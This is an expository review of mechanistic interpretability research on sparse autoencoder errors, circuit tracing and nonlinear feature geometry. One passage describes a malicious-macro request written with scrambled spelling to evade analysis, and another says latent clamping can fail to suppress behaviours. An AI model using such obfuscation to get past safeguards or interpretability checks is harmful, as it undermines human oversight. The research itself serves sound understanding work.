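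The result then depends on how closely an SAE's outputs resemble real activations. When the team used sums of random vectors instead, the method failed even without noise. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that real activations are more than "bags of SAE latents". A real activation sits on a plateau, a region where small changes hardly affect the model's output. Artificial activations assembled from latents lacked such plateaus, even when their statistics and geometry imitated those of real ones.

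Gradient pursuit searches for latents better than the encoder does, but it did not reduce the nonlinear error, which suggests that the encoder's choice of latents is not the cause. The error could still come from the dictionary's directions, from the limit on active latents, or from the model itself, if some of its variables are not directions. The regressions cannot separate these sources, and when researchers draw a circuit of latents, they put the error from all of them into one unlabeled node.

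## Does the unexplained remainder drive what the model does?

A reconstruction error might have no bearing on a particular behavior even if it is large, or carry the only signal the behavior depends on even if it is small. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using the variance unexplained or the loss recovered. Those who trace circuits therefore include the error in the diagram as a separate "error node" and measure its effects as they would a latent's. Error nodes have mattered in the circuits researchers have examined closely, though it is often unclear why.

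### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at every layer of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter research model. The reconstruction errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance. Each reconstruction and its error add up to the original activation, so splitting activations this way doesn't change the model's output, and every latent and every error can become a node in a graph.

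The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ from patching its value on the second prompt into a run on the first:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\mathrm{clean}} \mid a = a_{\mathrm{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

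Measuring each node's effect on $m$ directly takes a separate run for each node. Marks and colleagues instead estimated the effect by multiplying $a_{\mathrm{patch}} - a_{\mathrm{clean}}$ by the slope of $m$ with respect to $a$, averaged over ten points between the two values. They included nodes with a large enough estimated effect in the circuit.

To score a circuit $C$, they replaced every node outside it with its average over the dataset and computed the faithfulness

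$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every node averaged. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance, while a circuit built from neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. This comparison flatters the latents, because some of the nodes were errors. A neuron is a single number, but an error node is a whole vector with room for many unexplained variables. Marks and colleagues therefore ablated the error nodes and measured again. Losing the MLP and attention errors did limited harm. Losing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that a circuit of any size could reach.

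They also tried the reverse, ablating a few latents while leaving every error in place, and this too eliminated the model's performance on the task. So neither the latents nor the errors alone are enough for Pythia to handle agreement.

A circuit small enough to read explains less. Marks and colleagues drew one with 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry this information past the end of the clause. This is a sensible account of how the model could do the task, but the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21.

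### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution graphs apply the same idea to larger models, one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used them on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If $z^{(k)}$ holds the latents' activity at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $l$ is

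$$\hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to l}\, z^{(k)}$$

Substituting these predictions for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. With 10 million latents, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since the team kept only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Still, a diagram of the replacement model would often describe how to reach a different answer. The team therefore corrects the replacement separately for each prompt:

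1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, meaning how much each attention head at each token reads from every earlier token, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations.
2. Hold those patterns and factors fixed.
3. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. This constant is the error node.
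4. Draw a node for every active latent, every prompt token, every error and the likeliest next tokens.
5. Compute the edges between nodes, then remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.

Holding attention and rescaling fixed makes the path from one latent to the next linear. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all direct paths between them. The edges into a latent add up exactly to its score before thresholding. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing a computation backward has to stop at them.

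*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected replacement matches the original model exactly on only the one prompt, because the errors are specific to that prompt. An exact match is also not evidence that the latents are good, because a transcoder with no latents would match exactly too, with error nodes that contained the entire output of every MLP.

Better evidence comes from changing a latent and checking whether the original model and the replacement model respond alike. Ameisen and colleagues found that the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the change, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at ranking effects, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first on the second.

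Setting a latent to zero often did not change the original model's output, so the team had to set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They suspect these interventions capture only part of the mechanism. If the latents for Texas held everything the model represents about Texas, zeroing them should be enough. The rest could be in the error nodes, or in related latents the team left out of the group.

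### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens, but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly shows latents for the earlier "Sally" promoting the output "Sally", but this explains almost nothing because it omits the interesting step, in which an attention head finds the earlier "Aunt" and reads the token after it. Researchers had already used older methods to work out this mechanism in much simpler models.

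A multiple-choice question shows how much a graph can leave out. Asked in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a latent that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model picked 1945. The team later found three latents that are active on correct answers, and interventions confirmed that they play a crucial role. The team could only conjecture how these latents direct attention to the right option.

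No error node marks either gap. The graph has an ordinary edge where the missing computation should be, so it can omit the step that determines the answer even when it has very little error. Inactive latents cause a similar problem. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers requires explaining why the "unable to answer" latents are inactive, but an attribution graph normally includes only active latents.

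### How much influence passes through error nodes

For the computation that a graph does cover, two scores measure how much comes from error nodes. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and dividing by the total coming into its target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

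The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for a graph of how the 18-layer model continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder gave a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Using a separate transcoder for each layer gave almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

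The two scores diverge because small errors compound. If every node gets 80 percent of its input from non-error nodes, 80 percent of the influence is traceable one step back, 64 percent two steps back and 41 percent four steps back. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths. On a different prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

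Pruning a graph to make it readable lowers its completeness score, because pruned nodes count as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting kept 55 nodes, which lowered completeness to 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

Better transcoders raise the scores somewhat. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts and found that the best one beat a per-layer design with the same number of active latents by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness. The design with the worst reconstruction came second on replacement. It had 452 active latents per token, against 360 for the two designs above, and the paper attributes its score to the extra paths these latents offer. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone understands the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and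 Transcoders* (2026) notes that using every MLP neuron as a node gives a replacement score of exactly 1.0.

Error nodes can also dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for a malicious office macro, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were errors, so the team could not trace the inputs to the latents related to refusal. The prompt looked little like the transcoder's training data, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards have good reason to write prompts like that.

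In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku with 30 million latents. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is the tool builders' own judgment, made without a fixed criterion, and it does not separate failures caused by error nodes from those caused by attention or by graphs that were too complicated. Their published case studies come from the successful quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

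The team's work on rhyming couplets shows how hard it is to interpret a failure to find latents. In about half of the poems they examined, they found that Haiku activates latents for words that could end the second line, such as "rabbit", before writing that line. Suppressing these latents changes the line. In the other half, either the transcoder had no latents for the planned words or Haiku did not plan, and the team could not tell which from the graphs.

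### The errors behind subject-verb agreement

Researchers later examined the error nodes themselves by repeating the agreement analysis on Google's Gemma 2 2B with the public Gemma Scope SAEs. A typical prompt was "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model should continue with a plural verb such as "go".

They first found that a single prompt can distort the average faithfulness score. The score divides by the whole model's performance minus the empty circuit's, and this difference is close to zero whenever the model has little preference between the two verbs. Suppose the whole model scores 0.5 on some prompt, the empty circuit 0.3 and the tested circuit 1.3. The faithfulness is then (1.3 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 5. If the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.5 on nine other prompts, this one prompt raises the average from 0.5 to 0.95.

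The team removed the outliers by keeping only prompts where the log probability of the right verb exceeded that of the wrong one by more than 4. The score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. Some of the fall may reflect the change in prompts, since only a third of the prompts passed the filter. On those that passed, the circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely the other half, so the average of 0.526 does not describe how it performed on a typical prompt.

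Next they ablated the residual-stream error nodes at the last token, in all but the last two layers, by replacing each with its average. Faithfulness dropped from 1 to 0.13, even though every latent could still change in response. With the errors still ablated, restoring about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 to their values from a run without ablation raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the variant of the experiment. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 alone had no major effect.

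Most of the damage therefore passes through latents at layers 18 and 19. The errors' contribution to these latents is less clear. At around layer 16, attention copies information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the last token, and one latent at layer 18 represents a plural subject. Restoring such latents gives the later layers something close to the answer, which would repair many kinds of earlier damage. The recovery was incomplete, so some of the errors' influence probably bypasses these latents.

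### Why removing the errors does so much damage

The team's preferred explanation was that Gemma computes the relevant features in stages. Under cross-layer superposition, several layers each add a piece of a feature to the residual stream. An SAE trained on an early layer might have no latent for the unfinished feature, so the pieces would remain in its error until a later layer completes the feature. The strong recovery at layers 18 and 19 would be expected if the errors up to that point were mostly unfinished versions of the latents there.

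Cross-layer transcoders offer related evidence, since they can collapse a feature that builds up over many layers into one latent. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder had latents only at the first layer. But the simpler graph may be less accurate. In the per-layer version, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer version doesn't show it.

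The errors might simply contain complete features that the SAEs failed to learn. The Gemma team found this hard to reconcile with their circuit, where error nodes fed strongly into the error nodes of later layers but had few links to latents. About a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same features, even though the grammatical task occurs in nearly every text. But these SAEs share a training objective, so they may all fail to learn the same kinds of features, such as a weak variable that needs several latents. SAEs may represent a token's position badly for the same reason.

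The model might also have redundant mechanisms. Training could leave behind an early, crude way of tracking the subject, which the model still uses alongside a better one that the SAEs capture. But losing a backup should not reduce performance to 13 percent.

The error nodes must contain something that depends on the subject, because patching them in from a prompt with the opposite number shifts the model toward the opposite verb. But the model may also fail partly because ablation moves its activations outside the range that later layers can handle, and any large change could do similar damage. One way to check would be to restore the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, assuming the nonlinear part mostly comes from the SAE itself.

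The team ablated errors by setting them either to zero or to their average, with mixed results. Zeroing should push the model further from its normal range, and it did more harm when applied across adjacent layers. But when the team restored 100 latents in layers 16 to 19, faithfulness returned to 1.0 with zeroed errors and stayed lower with averaged ones. They had no explanation for this.

Self-repair makes all of these ablations hard to interpret. When the team ablated errors in only a few neighboring layers at a time, faithfulness before layer 10 stayed between 0.8 and 1. Those errors may matter little, or other parts of the model may have made up for their loss, as attention layers appeared to do in *The Hydra Effect*. Ablating the errors in eight layers at once, from 11 to 18, reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. Removing more errors at once leaves less of the model able to compensate,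 so small ablations tend to understate how much the errors matter. Large ablations may overstate it because they produce activations that the model would never have in normal use.

SAE errors can matter to people who use latents to control a model. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that when someone tries to suppress a behavior by clamping latents, the behavior can persist through the part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained.

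### Latents that do not add up to an explanation

Latents may not explain even the part of the model that they capture. In a project written up by David, a team used a version of Marks and colleagues' method to try to explain how GPT-2 small continues five short passages. For each passage, the team found the latent with the largest effect on the prediction and looked at which tokens it promoted.

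Only two of the five latents matched the model's choice. One promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Make America Great", where the model gave "Again" a probability of 95 percent, the top latent promoted capitalized transition words. For a song lyric that the model continued with "hello", the top latent promoted computer code.

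Tracing the two successful latents backward didn't help. Of the three strongest inputs to each, two had no clear meaning and one concerned casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for both latents, although closing a parenthesis and quoting Hamlet have little in common. David concluded that SAEs trained on separate layers give approximations too local to chain into an explanation, and that circuits need cross-layer methods. Five passages is a small sample, and looking only at the strongest latent would miss a prediction that many weak latents produce together. Still, the result shows that a list of influential latents can fail to explain why the model wrote what it did.

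The influential latents also change from one prompt to the next, which adds to the difficulty. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether the same parts of a circuit recur across examples of a task (consistency) and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others (specificity). They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, they took the top 10 percent of units by estimated effect. They defined the task's circuit as the units that were in this top 10 percent in at least half of the examples.

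They tested SAE latents only on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives two measures. The first is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The second is how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's, as a percentage of the task's original accuracy.

| Unit | Share that recurs | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
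|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 91 to 100% (range over tasks) | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The same attention heads and MLP layers matter in nearly every example of a task, but ablating one task's circuit damages the other tasks just as much. Latents and neurons are more specific to a task, but mostly different ones matter from one example to the next. Latents are more consistent across examples than neurons, though most of that difference comes from the addition task.

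In the clearest case, the model reads a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" and has to supply "Frodo". Ablating the 256 latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each example's own top latents lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between sentences. The error nodes kept their original values throughout, so they may have helped preserve accuracy in the first test.

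The choice of method for estimating effects also matters, and can affect the resulting circuit more than the task does. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either). Under one of those methods, circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

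### Better reconstruction and joint effects

One might hope that SAEs with smaller errors would at least make the effects of latents easier to predict. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by taking the 16 most active latents on a prompt and removing them in many different combinations. Everything else in the activation stayed the same, including the reconstruction error. Let $g(S)$ be some measure of the model's behavior when only the latents in set $S$ remain. If their effects simply add up, then a formula of the form

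$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

predicts $g(S)$ exactly. The share of the variance in $g$ that the best such formula fails to explain is called $\mathrm{SAR}_1$.

An additive formula can fail when latents are redundant. Suppose either of two latents is enough to produce a behavior, so $g$ stays at 1 when one is removed and drops to 0 when both are. The best additive formula predicts 0.25 with neither latent, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, which leaves a third of the variance unexplained.

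In practice, addition often worked quite well. Ma and colleagues found small values of $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ for many behaviors. They also compared the latents with random rotations of the same directions in 18 combinations of model and behavior. The latents had lower values in all 18, which suggests that SAEs find useful directions. Adding a term for each pair of latents also improved the predictions in all 18.

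They then compared six SAEs trained at the same point in Gemma 3 1B, using three behaviors. For each prompt, they recorded how often the additive formula got the direction of an effect wrong, and how far the combination of latents it ranked best fell short of the actual best one. The fraction of variance unexplained had correlations of only −0.11 to 0.03 with these two errors, so an SAE's reconstruction quality was almost no guide to how well its latents predicted joint effects. The correlations for $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ were 0.20 to 0.43, which is less surprising because it also measures how badly the additive formula fits.

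Additive predictions were much worse for steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B and tried 1,024 combinations of them on a set of exam questions. Ranking the combinations by the sum of their separate effects gave a correlation of 0.59 with the real ranking, and including the effects of pairs raised it to 0.78.

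## Can a representation have a shape that no single feature direction captures?

Using latents or steering directions assumes that a model represents each variable as a strength along one direction. This fits some variables badly, such as the days of the week. They repeat after seven steps, so a model that stored them as strengths from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday would put Sunday furthest from Monday, the day after it.

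People use the term "nonlinear feature" for two different claims. The first is that a feature can need several dimensions. If a list of $d$ numbers, $f(t)$, describes the feature on text $t$, then the feature adds $V f(t)$ to the activation, where $V$ is a matrix with $d$ columns. An ordinary direction is the case $d = 1$. With more columns, the feature can trace a circle or a twisting curve, but it still lies in a linear subspace, and later layers can read it by matrix multiplication. The second, more radical claim is that a model can store a variable without giving it its own subspace, so that no matrix can separate it from the other variables.

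Engels, Michaud and colleagues first circulated *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) under a title that said only that some features were not linear. After some debate, they agreed that their features are linear in the sense of lying in a low-dimensional subspace. There is good evidence for such features in large language models, but the best evidence for the more radical claim, that some features are not linear even in this sense, comes from small recurrent networks.

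### When two dimensions make one feature

Any two directions span a plane, so we need a test to tell a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place roughly are, or never active together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

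Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so the team measures how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around a line (or a flat surface in higher dimensions):

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

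A circle is a shape that no single direction captures. The two coordinates of a point on it depend on each other however the axes are rotated. On the unit circle, for example, if one coordinate is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8. And if the seven days of the week are arranged in a ring, a straight line can pass through at most two of them.

To find candidates, the team grouped SAE latents with similar directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found rings of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among 1,000 groups on a score combining the two indices. Weekdays and months also formed rings in Mistral 7B, an open model. The radius of each ring varies with how strongly the feature is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

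GPT-2 has the rings but can't do calendar arithmetic. It correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", so the presence of a ring is no evidence that a model uses it for arithmetic. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, and both did much better with months. In these two models, the team fitted a circle to the activations on the starting day, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. Testing many radii and angles in Mistral showed that the angle encodes the day.

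Setting everything else to its average disabled any backup mechanisms, so something other than the circle may also be able to control the answer. It is also unclear how common such features are. The team found few they could interpret and could not say whether the others were rare, had more dimensions, or the clustering had missed them.

### Adding numbers by turning a dial

A circle makes some calculations easy. Put a number $a$ at the angle $2\pi a/T$ on a circle that repeats every $T$ steps. Adding $b$ then means turning by $2\pi b/T$, and the new horizontal coordinate is

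$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

With $T = 10$, 27 sits at 7 tenths of a turn and 64 at 4 tenths. These add up to one full turn and a tenth, so the last digit of 27 + 64 is 1. The formula needs both coordinates of both numbers, so a model that kept only one coordinate could not apply it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found this kind of representation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They modeled the activation on the token for a number $a$ as a matrix times nine functions of $a$: $a$ itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the shape a generalized helix because $a$ keeps rising while the other coordinates cycle.

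When GPT-J adds $a$ and $b$, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for $a + b$, and later MLPs turn it into logits.

To test the helix, they ran a problem with a different first number, patched in the fitted activation for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer. The principal components are the nine directions along which the activations vary most. They have as many dimensions as the helix but no assumed shape.

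| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

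The helix does best on addition and subtraction, as expected. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, it had no causal effect, so the nine functions aren't just flexible enough to fit anything. But the helix does worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks, so GPT-J's representation of numbers evidently has structure that the helix leaves out. Other researchers, whom Kantamneni and Tegmark cite, attribute the same models' arithmetic to a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons.

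### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed case is line-break prediction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) explained in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Language models learn this task without anyone setting it, because much of their training text breaks lines at a fixed width. To predict a break, the model must track the number of characters in the current line and the width of the lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

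The team averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variance. Such a curve is a manifold, a shape that looks like a line (or a flat sheet) at close range. A linear regression on the activations predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which many researchers would have reported as a "character count direction". A regression can succeed on such a curve because the curve advances along some direction as it twists.

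To keep 150 counts far enough apart in one dimension, the model would need vastly longer activations for long lines of text than for short ones. A curve can keep neighboring counts apart while all the activations stay about the same length.

The curve also lets attention heads compare two counts. A head scores each earlier token by the dot product of two vectors, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one. Suppose, to simplify, that the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ lie on circles at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$. If the head's matrices turn the first by a small angle $\delta$, the score is

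$$\cos(\theta_i + \delta - \theta_k)$$

which is largest when the count is slightly below the width. On a line, the score would be the product of two lengths, which just keeps growing and has no peak where the two nearly match.

Haiku's "boundary heads" work much like this. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's matrices raise this to almost 1 when the width is just above the count. One head alone could not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, but several heads with different offsets together make the number clear. Near the end of the network, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. This boundary distinguished real line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is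 chance and 1 is perfect.

The team confirmed that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Ablating it greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. Replacing one count's average activation with another's changed whether Haiku broke the line. The geometry also explains why the heads attend where they do, which an attribution graph with frozen attention leaves out.

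### Covering a circle with latents

The dictionary represented the character count with ten latents instead of one. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and about two were active at a time.

Let a feature trace a circle of radius 1, and give an SAE $n$ evenly spaced latents, of which one can be active at a time. If a point lies at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest latent, the best reconstruction has length $\cos\varphi$ and leaves an error of length $\sin\varphi$. The angle is never more than $\pi/n$, so the average squared error is

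$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n} \sin^2\varphi \; d\varphi \;=\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

Every point has length 1 and the points average to zero, so this error is also the fraction of variance unexplained. It is 18.2 percent for 4 latents, 5.0 percent for 8 and 1.3 percent for 16. When the number of latents $n$ is large, the error is close to $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so doubling $n$ cuts it to about a quarter. It stays above zero for any finite $n$.

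Four latents pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes would reconstruct the circle perfectly if two could be active at once. Training for sparsity discourages this solution. If the penalty is on total activity, it averages $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, per point for the four latents and about 1 for a fine covering.

With 16 latents, each one is active on a sixteenth of the circle, and its label would describe that arc. No latent in the dictionary represents position on the circle. Ablating one latent has no effect on 15 out of 16 points, so each latent looks unimportant when its effect is averaged over many prompts, even if the circle completely controls the behavior. The circuit also becomes harder to read, because if ten latents cover one curve and ten cover another, a single rotation that compares the two curves can appear as up to a hundred edges. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity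 tax" on the interpretation. The error is misleading too. With 8 latents, a linear regression on the activation would predict only 5 percent of the error, and the rest would count as nonlinear even though the circle lies in a plane.

The latents were still the best starting point. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned which quantities to look for from the latents. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues clustered latents at layer 8 and found a plane that also worked for interventions at layer 6. A circle fitted directly to the layer-8 activations had almost no effect there. The hard part is recognizing that a group of latents belongs together, which is fairly easy for weekdays or character counts, since they have a known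 order, but much harder for a variable that nobody has thought of.

### What curves do to larger dictionaries

If an SAE can always reduce its error by covering a common curve more finely, it might use new latents on that curve instead of on rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this would happen. They assume that the $i$th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. The best way to divide $N$ latents then depends on whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is larger.

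If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, covering a curve soon stops paying, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number found grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, doubling the dictionary's size would increase the number of features found by only about 62 percent. In one simulation, a single very common manifold with a small $\beta$ took up almost the whole dictionary, and an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

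By this rule a circle is harmless, because its error shrinks as $n^{-2}$. Shapes with more dimensions are worse. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and SAEs could keep improving with more than 10,000 latents. One of their rough guesses at $\alpha$, based on how language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34. That would make $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$ for these spheres, which is the harmful case.

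Michaud and colleagues also found a reason for optimism. When they let the distance from the center vary, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, apparently because these SAEs had learned a set of axes instead of a covering. The rings in real language models do vary in radius, so this may be the more realistic case. In the public SAEs for Gemma 2, the researchers didn't find the large numbers of nearly parallel latents that a very fine covering would produce. However, Haiku's character count does have a covering, though of only ten latents, and similar latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste much of their capacity on coverings.

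### A code that uses magnitude

When a representation is circular, researchers can still find the plane that contains the circle. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe networks in which a variable has no subspace. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Networks of every size learned the task, the smallest with 95 percent accuracy.

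The team tested the obvious guess that each position in the sequence has its own subspace. They learned a rotation of the final vector, assigned its dimensions to positions, and swapped one position's dimensions between two sequences. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighboring tokens. The table gives the percentage of interventions that produced exactly the right output, by the number of dimensions in the network's vector.

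| What the intervention assumes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A magnitude for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The smallest networks use magnitude. A token has the same direction $e$ wherever it occurs, and its position sets the scale:

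$$h \approx s_1 e_{i_1} + s_2 e_{i_2} + s_3 e_{i_3} + \cdots$$

Suppose the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "b, d, b" becomes 1.01 times the direction for b plus 0.1 times the direction for d. The network outputs the strongest token, b, and subtracts its contribution at scale 1, which leaves d as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The scheme saves room, since giving each of 30 symbols a separate direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, and a 64-dimensional vector can fit only 64 at right angles.

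No projection isolates the second token, because every direction passes through all the layers of the representation. On the networks with 64 dimensions, a linear probe and a probe with a nonlinear hidden layer both failed to decode the whole sequence at once. The only probes that succeeded decoded one token at a time, removing each before decoding the next. When a probe fails, even a nonlinear one, it may therefore be only because it used the wrong procedure.

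The bottom row of the table shows that magnitude interventions also work on the largest networks, where subspace interventions work perfectly, so a successful intervention doesn't settle which code a network uses. The argument for onions is strongest in the small networks because the alternatives fail there. The same subspace method succeeded on control networks of that size that didn't receive their own output as input, so the method probably didn't cause the failures.

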